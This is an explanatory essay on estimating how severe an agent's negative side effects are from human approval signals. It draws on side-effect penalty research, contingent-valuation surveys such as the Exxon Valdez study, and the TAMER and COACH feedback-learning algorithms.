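# Inferring the severity of side effects from binary and graded approval

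## Side effects, penalties and approval signals

An agent carrying out a task can damage things its instructions never mention. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give the example of a robot that has to push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. Its designers gave it everything the job requires but overlooked a rug on the route, so the robot dirties the rug by pushing the box over it. A person who sees this can disapprove, which gives the robot some reason to avoid the rug. But disapproval alone doesn't show how much a dirty rug matters, such as whether it is worse than a scraped wall or worth a detour of several minutes to avoid. Research on learning from approval has to infer the severity of the damage from signals that often contain very little information about it.

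### The box-pushing task as a decision process

Researchers usually model a task like this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent makes choices one step at a time. Each state records the facts that the robot can take into account, such as its position, whether it is pushing the box and the type of surface under it. In each state the robot can take actions, such as a push to the left, and the process includes the probability that each action leads to each other state. It also has a reward, which is a number for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

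In symbols, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, write the process as M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward. The last term, γ, is a discount factor that shrinks rewards that arrive later. A policy π then has, in each state s, the value

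V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The value is the reward for the next action plus the discounted average value of the states to which it may lead.

In the box task, each action takes one unit of time, so the task reward is −1 per action until the box arrives. Without discounting, a policy's value is minus the expected number of actions. If the route over the rug takes 10 pushes and the route around it takes 20, they score −10 and −20, so the robot crosses the rug. The calculation is correct, and the robot's description of the state may even include the rug. The problem is that the reward is −1 per action on both the rug and the bare floor.

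*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A negative reward for knocking over the vase would protect the vase, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage (Amodei and colleagues mention electrical sockets and the walls), and a designer is unlikely to think of them all. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives a similar list for a similar robot, which includes the vase, the furniture and people in the way. Researchers are therefore interested in having the agent learn about damage after deployment, from someone who can see it.

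### What counts as a negative side effect

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's action that the agent's model and objective leave out. Both conditions matter because an effect nobody minds doesn't need to be avoided, and the agent already accounts for an effect if its reward penalizes it correctly. Anand and Saisubramanian add that the effect is immediate, which makes it much easier to connect a person's reaction with the action that caused it.

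Saisubramanian and colleagues formally define side effects in terms of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through. A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows trajectory ζ in environment E. They call a side effect Markovian if a single action in a single state is enough to produce it immediately. Dirt on the rug is Markovian, but wear that shows only after a hundred crossings is not, so approval of one crossing at a time would be a poor way to find it.

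An agent can cause negative side effects even when its designers gave it a good goal. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), an overview of the field, cites self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds away.

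The overview sorts side effects by seven properties, of which severity and avoidability bear most directly on what a penalty has to do. Severity is how bad an effect is for the person affected, on a scale that allows effects to be compared. It ranges from mild effects that people can largely ignore to failures that force the operator to withdraw the system. The overview conjectures that many cases fall in between, such as a car that drives fast through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. A penalty makes sense only for these middling cases. Nobody wants to trade a pedestrian's life against journey time, and the usual remedy for safety-critical effects is to redesign the model and test it again. In the puddle case, it is reasonable to trade some risk of soaking pedestrians for a shorter journey, but the rate of exchange still has to be decided.

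A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task without any chance of causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. If every road to the destination has puddles, splashing may be unavoidable. A side effect counts as avoidable however inefficient that policy is, so a stain on the rug is avoidable even if the only clean route takes ten times as long. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this case to argue that a user may prefer some dirt. Avoidability also depends on the environment as well as the agent, since an unavoidable stain may become avoidable if a person rolls up the rug.

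The other five properties affect how easily anyone can learn about the damage or repair it. Breaking a vase is irreversible, while a mark on a wall can be painted over, though perhaps not by the robot. Effects may be common or rare, and certain or only probable, as when a robot occasionally slips and scratches the wall. Some effects stop the agent from finishing its task, but most don't, and those that don't are harder to notice at the design stage. Finally, the agent may or may not be able to observe the effect. Even a robot that can detect a scratch it has made may have no indication that anyone objects to scratches.

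### The penalty function

A penalty function, usually written R_N, with N for "negative side effect", assigns a penalty to the side effects of an action in a state. For example, when a robot pushes a box, R_N(s, a) is zero over bare floor and positive over a rug. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), the agent learns such a function from human feedback or from its own exploration once it is in use. It then plans again with one function for the task and another for the side effects.

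A separate penalty for side effects doesn't change the task part of the model, which the designers have already tested. It also lets the user see and adjust the trade-off between completing the task and avoiding damage, which would be hidden if both were combined into a single number.

In the 2022 paper, the penalty R_N,θ depends on the person as well as on the damage. θ is the user's tolerance, meaning how much of a side effect that person accepts in exchange for having the task done. Someone with an inherited carpet may mind a stain much more than someone with an old mat, even if the box, the dirt and the robot's policy are identical. A robot therefore can't learn a single correct R_N before it reaches a particular home. A penalty learned from several people's answers will also mix their tolerances, unless the learning method tracks who gave which answer.

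### Binary and graded approval

Ideally, the person would state the penalty directly, but Saisubramanian and colleagues say this is often unrealistic because few people can give an exact penalty for a randomly chosen action. Giving approval is easier, since the person only has to judge an action that the agent takes or proposes.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) treat such a verdict as a mapping from a target to a value in a set V. Binary approval uses two values, V = {−1, 1}, for disapprove and approve. Graded approval uses more than two ordered values, such as the ratings V = {1, 2, …, 10}. Grades need not be numbers. In what Anand and Saisubramanian call annotated approval, a person who disapproves of an action also marks its side effect as mild or severe. In their example, breaking a vase is a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe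 one on a hard floor, a difference that binary approval would not record.

A binary answer can be treated as a comparison between the severity of an effect, h, and a threshold, τ, above which a person disapproves. If the person is consistent and judges by severity alone, disapproval shows that h > τ and approval shows that h ≤ τ. A signal with three grades has two thresholds and places h below, between or above them. More grades make the intervals narrower, but they still only rank severity. A rating of 8 for damage need not mean twice the damage of a 4, and two people who both answer "severe" may be using different thresholds.

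A planner needs a numerical penalty, so someone has to convert each approval or disapproval into a number. Saisubramanian and colleagues give approved actions a penalty of zero and disapproved actions a fixed positive penalty k. The person giving feedback decides which actions are acceptable, and the designer chooses the size of k.

How feedback is given also affects what it implies about severity. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish feedback that the system requests from feedback that people volunteer. They suggest that a volunteered thumbs-down tends to mark a strong reaction. If so, it is better evidence of serious damage than one given on request. Silence is harder to interpret, though it may count as agreement. They also distinguish verdicts on one action from verdicts on a whole episode, such as cleaning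 a room. A verdict on one action points to the cause of the damage, but Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people may find it difficult to judge an action without seeing the behaviour it is part of.

Many studies avoid these difficulties by using simulated feedback, in which a program computes approval from a known penalty function. Experiments can then be large and repeatable, and researchers can check the learned penalty against the true one. However, researchers cannot learn from simulated feedback where real people set their thresholds or whether those thresholds change.

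### Why a penalty needs a size

When a harmless route takes no extra time, the agent can choose correctly from the sign of the penalty alone. Otherwise it has to choose between one kind of damage and another, or between damage and delay, and the right choice depends on the sizes of the penalties. Suppose the robot has three routes for its box, and the owner could express the severity of each kind of damage as the number of extra pushes worth making to prevent it.

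| Route | Pushes | Damage | Severity to the owner, in pushes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the rug | 10 | Dirty rug | 9 | 19 |
| Along the wall | 12 | Scraped paint | 3 | 15 |
| Over clear floor | 20 | None | 0 | 20 |

The route along the wall is best for the owner. But if the robot learns from binary approval and the owner disapproves of both the dirty rug and the scraped paint, both get the same penalty k. Pushes plus penalties then total 10 + k for the rug, 12 + k for the wall and 20 for the long way round. The robot crosses the rug if k is below 10 and takes the long way round if k is above 10. It never goes along the wall, because that route always takes two more pushes than crossing the rug. If a cupboard blocks the clear floor, so that some damage is unavoidable, the robot crosses the rug whatever k is, as it did before the owner disapproved of anything.

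Graded approval helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. If the robot is told that the stain is severe and the scrape mild, it ranks the two correctly. However, it will choose the wall only if the penalty for the stain exceeds the penalty for the scrape by more than two pushes and the penalty for the scrape is less than eight. The ranking guarantees neither condition. Suppose the robot also learns that the stain is three times as bad as the scrape, and let w be the penalty for the scrape, in pushes. The robot crosses the rug if w is below 1, follows the wall if w is between 1 and 8, and goes the long way round if w is above 8. With the correct ratio the robot can choose the best route, but it still needs a value for w.

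Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same failure in a chemical plant. Their penalties are measures of change to the environment that designers specify without using human verdicts. An AI system controls the plant and is rewarded for its rate of production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some possible reactions release harmless oxygen and others release poison, but the penalty counts only mass. The system may therefore settle on a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic. Increasing the penalty eventually shuts the plant down, and reducing it leaves the risk of toxic waste. No setting in between makes the system prefer the harmless reaction, because the penalty ranks the effects wrongly.

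Learning a penalty from approval requires knowing how bad side effects are relative to each other, which gives the ratio between the stain and scrape penalties. It also requires knowing how bad they are relative to task reward, which is needed to determine w. Calling the penalty "large" doesn't determine w, because rewards have no natural scale. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that different reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy. The simplest example is multiplying a reward function by a positive constant. Doubling both the task reward and the penalty doesn't change the robot's behavior, so a penalty of 10 is meaningful only relative to the −1 for each push.

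The second question is also hard to answer because the two sides often come in different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. The two main ways to trade them off are a weight and slack. A weight is the number that multiplies the penalty when a designer adds it to the task reward. Slack is the largest loss of expected task reward that the user allows to reduce side effects. The right value for either depends on the user's tolerance, which researchers have also tried to measure by survey.

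## Yes-or-no votes at different prices: the Exxon Valdez survey

A single disapproval shows only that the damage exceeded someone's threshold, but researchers can estimate the severity of the damage from many such answers. If they also vary what people gain or lose by disapproving, they can express that severity in minutes or dollars. Economists have long used this method to value damage to nature, most prominently after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989.

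### A threshold with noise

When a person compares an effect's severity h with a fixed threshold τ, asking about the same effect again gives no new information because the answer is always the same. The answer also doesn't show how far the severity is above the threshold. For example, if τ is 2 on some scale, the person disapproves of both a dirty rug at 3 and a flooded house at 300.

Real people are less consistent. They overlook part of the damage, or they are in a bad mood. The usual model therefore adds a random error ε to the threshold, so that the person disapproves when h > τ + ε. A common assumption is that ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, for which the probability that ε falls below x is 1/(1 + exp(−x/n)). The noise scale n sets the width of the curve. Disapproval requires ε < h − τ, and putting h − τ in place of x gives

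P(disapprove) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h − τ)/n)).

The probability of disapproval is 50% when severity equals the threshold, 73% when it is n above the threshold and 88% when it is 2n above. Solving for severity gives h − τ = n · ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the disapproval rate. Noise therefore helps, because effects that a perfectly consistent person would treat alike can have different disapproval rates.

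From these votes alone, though, a researcher can work out the difference between two severities but not their ratio. If people disapprove of a scraped wall 73% of the time and of a dirty rug 88% of the time, the rug is worse by n. If the threshold τ is zero, the rug is twice as bad as the scrape (2n against n). If τ is 9n, the rug is only 10% worse (11n against 10n). A researcher can find τ by also asking about runs in which the robot damages nothing. If people disapprove of 12% of those, τ must be 2n, so the scrape is 3n and the rug is 4n.

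This works only if τ and n are the same for all three questions. Thresholds differ between strict and lenient users, and they may change with the agent's past behaviour. Even if τ and n stay the same, severity is measured in units of n, a measure of human inconsistency, which can't be compared directly with a number of pushes.

Very severe damage remains hard to measure. Disapproval rates of 99% and 99.9% correspond to severities 4.6n and 6.9n above the threshold. A group of 100 people would disapprove unanimously 37% of the time at the lower severity and 90% of the time at the higher one, so a unanimous verdict is weak evidence about which severity is correct.

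### How much one answer can carry

An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The limit is 1 bit for approve or disapprove, 1.58 bits for a choice between none, mild and severe, and 2.32 bits for a rating from 1 to 5. An answer reaches the limit only if every value was equally likely beforehand and the person makes no errors. When 99% of people disapprove, each answer carries at most 0.08 bits, so a question about obviously terrible damage reveals very little. The same is true of a three-grade scale if almost everything counts as severe.

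Two yes-or-no answers can carry 2 bits, which is more than one answer with three grades can. But if a person answers consistently, the second answer adds information only when its question uses a different threshold.

### Varying what is at stake

A researcher can move the threshold by changing what the damaging act achieves. Suppose a robot saves m minutes by pushing its box over the rug, and the owner disapproves if they value a clean rug more than the time saved. If severity is measured in minutes, the threshold is now m, which the researcher knows and controls.

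In an example with invented numbers, 80% of people disapprove of crossing the rug when it saves 2 minutes, 50% when it saves 6, and 20% when it saves 10. The 50% rate means h − 6 = 0, so the damage is worth about 6 minutes to the median person. The 80% rate means (6 − 2)/n = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so n is about 2.9 minutes. The third rate is a check on the model, which predicts log-odds of disapproval of (6 − 10)/n = −1.39 at 10 minutes, corresponding to 20%.

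If each push takes a minute, the penalty for the dirty rug is 6 pushes. This penalty is already on the scale of the task reward, so there is no separate weight to choose. Repeating the exercise for the scraped wall would also give the ratio between the two penalties.

When many people answer once each, n reflects differences between them as well as each person's inconsistency, and we cannot separate the two from the data. The results also depend on the assumed curve. A logistic curve extends below zero, so the illustration implies that 11% of people would welcome a dirty rug. A curve that rules this out could give nearly the same median but a different mean.

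Economists call such questions dichotomous choice and usually vary a price in them. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, set out the same threshold model with normally distributed noise. They trace its first use for a natural resource to Bishop and Heberlein's 1979 study of goose-hunting permits.

### The vote on escort ships

The Exxon Valdez struck a reef on 24 March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Fishing crews could document lost income, but most Americans who cared about the spill had never been to the Sound, and nothing they bought or did showed how much they cared. Economists use the term "passive use value" for the value people place on a resource they don't use themselves. To estimate how much of this value was lost, the State of Alaska funded a contingent valuation survey,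 in which interviewers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market.

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes a survey developed over 18 months of focus groups and pilots. The researchers sampled about 1,600 homes across the United States, chose one person at random in each, and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%. Interviewers spent nearly half of a 40-minute conversation explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another like it. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and households would pay a one-time extra federal tax. Interviewers also read out reasons for voting against the plan, such as having better uses for the money.

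Each person then said how they would vote if the plan cost their household a certain amount, which Carson and colleagues had randomly assigned from four prices. A vote for the plan corresponds to disapproval of the damage, since it means that preventing the damage is worth more to the voter than the price.

| First price | For | Against | Not sure | Next price after a vote for | Next price otherwise |
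|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% | $30 | $5 |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% | $60 | $10 |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% | $120 | $30 |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% | $250 | $60 |

Because prices were assigned at random, the fall in support from 67% to 34% is good evidence that people were weighing the damage against the cost. But support hardly changed between $30 and $60, so these first votes give only a rough estimate of the median.

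### Narrowing the estimate with a second price

The last two columns of the table show the follow-up prices. Economists call this a double-bounded question because the two answers can bound a person's limit from both sides. For example, someone who votes for the plan at $60 but refuses $120 has a limit between those prices. Of the people who started at $60, 21% accepted both prices, 29% accepted only $60, 10% refused $60 but accepted $30, and 40% refused both. With those frequencies, the two answers together can carry up to 1.85 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first vote alone.

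To combine the four groups, let F(x) be the share of households whose limit is at most x dollars. The probability of accepting $60 and refusing $120 is F(120) − F(60), and each other pair of answers has a similar expression. Carson and colleagues first looked for the F that makes all the observed answers most probable without assuming any shape for F. This yields only the share of households in each interval between prices. An estimated 71% would pay more than $5, 54% more than $30, 38% more than $60 and 9% more than $250. The median limit is therefore between $30 and $60.

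The same shares give a minimum for the mean if every household's limit is set at the bottom of its interval:

0.286 × 0 + 0.029 × 5 + 0.150 × 10 + 0.157 × 30 + 0.157 × 60 + 0.132 × 120 + 0.088 × 250 ≈ $53.60.

The 9% at the top contribute $22 of this, and nobody knows how far above $250 their limits lie. A yes at the highest price gives only a lower bound, which is the same problem as with the single disapproval.

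A Weibull curve, a flexible shape that excludes negative values, interpolates between the prices and gives a median of $30, with a 95% confidence interval of $26 to $35, and a mean of $97. Allowing for a group of households that would pay nothing lowers the mean to $79. Other standard curves gave similar medians but quite different means. This matters for setting a penalty because the total a population would pay depends on the mean, which yes-or-no votes estimate much less reliably than the median. Carson and colleagues cautiously multiplied the median by the 90.8 million English-speaking US households, for a total of about $2.8 billion. The minimum mean would have given $4.9 billion and the adjusted Weibull mean $7.2 billion.

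The drawback of the second answer is that the first price influences it. Of the people who started at $60, 51% accepted that price, but only 26% of those who started at $30 went on to accept $60. Randomly chosen groups of about 260 people would not differ this much by chance. Carson and colleagues suggest that some people who had accepted one price suspected the government of wasting the extra money, while others who had refused it doubted that a cheaper plan would work as well. Both reactions lower the estimate. Using the first votes alone left the median between $30 and $60 and changed the minimum mean by less than $2, but Carson and colleagues concede that some of the gain in precision from the second votes may not be real.

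### Reasons for a vote other than the damage

About 30% of the people who were first asked about $10 refused both that and $5. Some of them may not have cared about another spill, but others doubted that the escort ships would work or thought that the oil companies should pay for everything. Carson and colleagues estimated that the median would have been $42 instead of $30 if everyone had believed the plan to be fully effective, and $37 if nobody had objected that the oil companies should pay. With both corrections, and a third for people who expected more or less damage than the real spill had caused, the median rose to $48. Approval of a robot's behaviour could understate severity in the same way, for instance if the owner approves despite a stain because they doubt that the robot could have avoided it.

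Of the 141 people who said "not sure" at least once, 111 said it at one price and accepted a lower one, which suggests that the uncertain price was close to their limit. Carson and colleagues counted every "not sure" as a vote against, but a model of approval could use such an answer as a sign that severity is near the threshold.

Money is also an imperfect unit for severity. People with higher incomes were willing to pay more, which need not mean they thought the spill was worse. The direction of the exchange matters too. The survey asked people to give something up to prevent damage, whereas the rug illustration asked them to accept damage in return for time. Carson and colleagues regard compensation as the right measure for a loss that has already happened, and economic theory implies that people will ask at least as much in compensation as they would pay for prevention. They measured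 willingness to pay instead because it was the lower figure and because people find it implausible that anyone would pay them to accept an oil spill.

### Answers that cost nothing

Nobody in the survey would receive a tax bill because of their vote. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, appointed a panel to judge whether such hypothetical answers were reliable. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Their evidence included an experiment by Duffield and Patterson on keeping water flowing in two Montana rivers. One group said whether they would donate, and another could donate on the spot. More people offered money when the offer was hypothetical, but the sums were much the same. Because people exaggerated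 whether they would give, not how much, the result is a particular worry for a method built on yes-or-no answers.

Murphy and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies that compared hypothetical with real payments, and found a median overstatement of 35%. Kevin Boyle cites the review in his foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues. If respondents overstated every answer by the same proportion, the ratio between two kinds of damage would not change, but both penalties would be too large relative to the task. If the 6 minutes in the illustration were inflated by 35%, the true figure would be about 4.4 minutes. The panel saw no mechanical way to make such corrections. With a household robot, a simpler remedy may be to make the owner wait the extra minutes.

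### The same price for 2,000 birds and 200,000

A learned penalty would have a more serious problem if people named about the same price regardless of how much damage there was, because the price would then not measure severity.

Desvousges and colleagues, whose work Exxon funded, tested this with shoppers at two malls. They told the shoppers about waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, a migration route through the middle of North America, and asked each person the most they would pay to have the ponds covered. They told separate groups that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

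| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean | Median | Mean per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean by a tenth and left the median unchanged. Most of the statistical tests showed no difference between the groups, although one model gave weak evidence of a higher value for 200,000 birds. The answers varied so widely that samples of this size could have missed a modest increase, but not one close to proportional to the number of birds. A designer who calculated a penalty per bird from the smallest case would set it about 90 times as high as one who used the largest.

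Economists disagree about the cause. People may care less about each additional bird, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see why the extra value should drop to zero when the first 2,000 were worth a substantial sum. The wording may have contributed, since shoppers read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", and may have regarded both as small. A third explanation is that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Arrow and colleagues point out that such an answer would show that a person approved of the programme, not how much it was worth to them. In that case, a dollar amount would provide little more information about severity than a yes.

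Open-ended questions could also be to blame. The panel considered them unreliable because people rarely have to put a price on a public good, and because they can name a large sum to make a point without having to pay it. It recommended yes-or-no votes at a stated price, as in the Alaskan survey. However, that survey did not vary the size of the spill, so it did not directly test sensitivity to scale. Carson and colleagues offer indirect evidence that people who expected the next spill to be worse than the Exxon Valdez would pay more to prevent it, while those who expected a milder one would pay less. But people who care more about the coast may also expect worse damage, so this evidence is much weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

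### The panel's verdict and the replies

Arrow and colleagues accepted neither side's case in full. They held that a well-run survey is reliable enough to be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", though it would not set the final sum. They also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers, and would judge its findings unreliable if the answers varied too little with the scale of the damage.

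In defense of the method, an article in Choices (1993) argued that surveys would have to perform very poorly to justify leaving out passive use altogether. Carson and colleagues add that ignoring such losses in effect allows a company to harm protected places at little or no cost. They also maintain that well-designed surveys elicit values that change with what is on offer, and they report that a repeat of the Alaskan survey two years later gave almost identical results. The repeat doesn't settle the argument about the birds, because answers can be stable and still insensitive to scale.

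Boyle, who had worked on the bird study, defended its influence in his 2010 foreword but conceded that the test was demanding. Each shopper saw only one number of birds, whereas people in a market can compare alternatives before choosing. Economists have since moved towards choice experiments, in which each person sees several levels of damage at different prices. Boyle cites evidence that people's answers then vary more with the scale of the damage, but also signs that the answers may exaggerate more what people would pay.

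Comparing options doesn't always make people's answers more consistent. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) tested whether people would pay more to protect a larger set of species than to protect part of it. Separate groups gave higher values for the larger set, but paired answers from the same people did not pass the test. The dispute has also moved on to how large a response to scale is enough, which Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) discuss in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, a reply to Desvousges, Mathews and Train.

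The NOAA panel itself proposed using comparisons, because market researchers find it easier to estimate how much people want one product relative to another than how much they would pay for either. Arrow and colleagues suggested that the government commission careful valuations of a few reference spills, from small to large. Later surveys could then ask whether people would pay much more, more, about the same, less or much less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a reference spill. These graded answers would be tied to known amounts, unlike the bare labels "mild" and "severe". For a robot, the equivalent would be to measure the severity of one stain in minutes and ask owners to grade other damage against it.

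## Whether approval rates the act or the change: the dog-training study

In the Alaskan survey, the price named in the question set each voter's threshold. When someone watches a robot at work, the threshold depends partly on what they have come to expect of it. A thumbs-down may mean that an action was bad, or only that it was worse than what the robot usually does. An agent that confuses the two can learn a penalty of the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Two learning algorithms, from 2009 and 2017, make opposite assumptions about which of these meanings feedback has.

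### Feedback as a rating: TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and sends positive or negative signals. Knox and Stone assumed that this person has already considered the long-term effects of an action, so each signal directly labels what the agent has just done, and the agent only has to learn to predict the labels. If Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted signal for action a in state s, and h is the signal the person actually gives, the simplest form of the update is

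Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · (h − Ĥ(s, a)).

The step size α sets how far one signal moves the prediction. If α is 0.2 and the prediction starts at 0, three signals of +5 move it to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. If people judged only side effects, −Ĥ could be the penalty.

Knox and Stone conjectured, without testing it, that people raise their standards as an agent improves, and they recommended learning methods that can adapt to changing ratings. Adapting has a drawback when the ratings are used to set a penalty. If an owner becomes stricter, the penalty for a scraped wall will rise even though the owner minds the scrape no more than before.

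### Feedback as a comparison: COACH

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, made the moving standard part of what the signal means. Their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), treats feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero. When the agent adopts a better action, V rises until it equals Q, so the praise for that action fades. Once the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and a trainer who gave precisely this feedback would never praise the agent again.

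COACH stores no ratings. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, using the feedback f:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the agent takes common actions more often. Praise makes an action more likely, disapproval makes it less likely, and a signal of zero changes nothing. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the average update improves the policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) later gave a convergence proof for a variant of COACH under the same assumption.

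Each algorithm works best with the feedback it assumes. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with a simplified TAMER on a simulated grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without entering certain cells. When a simulated trainer rated actions on a fixed scale, TAMER did slightly better. When the trainer gave advantages, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes.

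They also constructed a case on a real robot in which praise made it abandon a correct action. One co-author used TAMER to train the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered the rating for staying still, and the robot drove forward. Under COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action it follows.

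### Training a virtual dog

To find out which kind of feedback people give, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They don't report how many took part. Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without walking through green squares. Before training, they saw examples of three behaviours. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

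Each participant then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, and "Do Nothing" at zero. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves, so it wasn't really learning. In the third run it always took the "alright" route. Only its reputation and its behaviour in the first two runs differed between the groups, so participants who rated only the act would give the first step of the third run the same score in every group.

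| Condition | First two runs | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Sign of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Positive |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Zero |
| Worsening | Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Negative |

On average, people who had seen a bad dog (the improving group) approved of the same step, while the others disapproved. The improving group's ratings differed significantly from those of each of the other two groups, which is good evidence that people were not giving the act a fixed rating.

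However, the advantage only partly explains the results. If trainers had rated the advantage alone, they would have left the slider near zero for the steady dog, which kept doing what it always did, and given the worsening dog the lowest scores. Instead, the steady dog had the lowest mean score, although the difference between it and the worsening dog was not significant. The steady dog's trainers may have lost patience after it ignored their feedback for two runs. Or people may judge both the act and the change, marking the detour down as a poor route and giving credit for any improvement. In that case, the steady dog's mean of −18.3 is roughly the rating of the act, and the improvement was worth about 28 points.

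The experiment is indirect evidence about harm. The step that people rated did no damage. The participants' instructions put the green squares off limits, so crossing them broke a stated rule and was not a side effect that the objective had left out. No one said how bad a crossing was, either. The trainers of the improving dog praised behaviour that still fell short, but its only remaining fault was a slow route. People might be much less willing to praise an agent that is still breaking things.

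### Two broken vases, then one

Suppose people do judge damage by comparison. A robot has been breaking two vases on every run, and one day it breaks only one. Its owner minds each broken vase as much as 5 extra pushes of the box, gives feedback in the same units, and judges only the damage. The owner's feedback then depends on how many vases the robot usually breaks.

| What the owner compares with | Two vases broken | One vase broken | None broken |
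|---|---|---|---|
| A usual run with two broken | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| A usual run with one broken | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| A usual run with none broken | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Nothing (a rating of the act) | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The owner's first response to the single broken vase is +5. If the robot takes this as a rating, its prediction for breaking one vase moves towards +5, which amounts to a penalty of −5, or a bonus. If the designer doesn't allow negative penalties, as in Saisubramanian and colleagues' rule that approved actions get no penalty, the penalty is zero. Suppose a third route breaks nothing but takes 3 more pushes. The owner would want the robot to take it, because saving a vase worth 5 outweighs 3 extra pushes. With a penalty of zero, the robot keeps breaking one vase per run.

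If the robot takes the +5 as an advantage, it learns that breaking one vase is 5 pushes better than breaking two. Like the disapproval rates in the threshold model, this gives only a difference in severity. Penalties of 5 for one vase and 10 for two would fit, but so would 0 and 5. The first pair follows only if the robot also assumes that the vases are equally valuable and that damage adds up. With those assumptions, it takes the longer route, as the owner would want. Without them, it would again need a response to a run with no damage. COACH itself doesn't calculate any of these penalties, because it only makes the better run more likely.

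The robot can also make the opposite mistake. An owner who rates the act might praise the robot because they never liked that vase. If the robot takes the praise as an advantage, it may infer a penalty of 5 for something its owner doesn't mind and take unnecessary detours.

Repetition helps to tell the two kinds of owner apart. If the robot breaks one vase per run for a week, an owner who judges by comparison will have stopped praising it by the end, while one who rates the act will respond as on the first day. An owner who combines the two judgements, as the dog trainers may have done, would praise the first run and disapprove of later ones. The later responses are more useful for inferring severity, because by then the owner is no longer rewarding the improvement. But praise may also fade for other reasons. Earlier researchers had also seen trainers give less feedback over time, and MacGlashan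 and colleagues point out that those trainers may have been tired.

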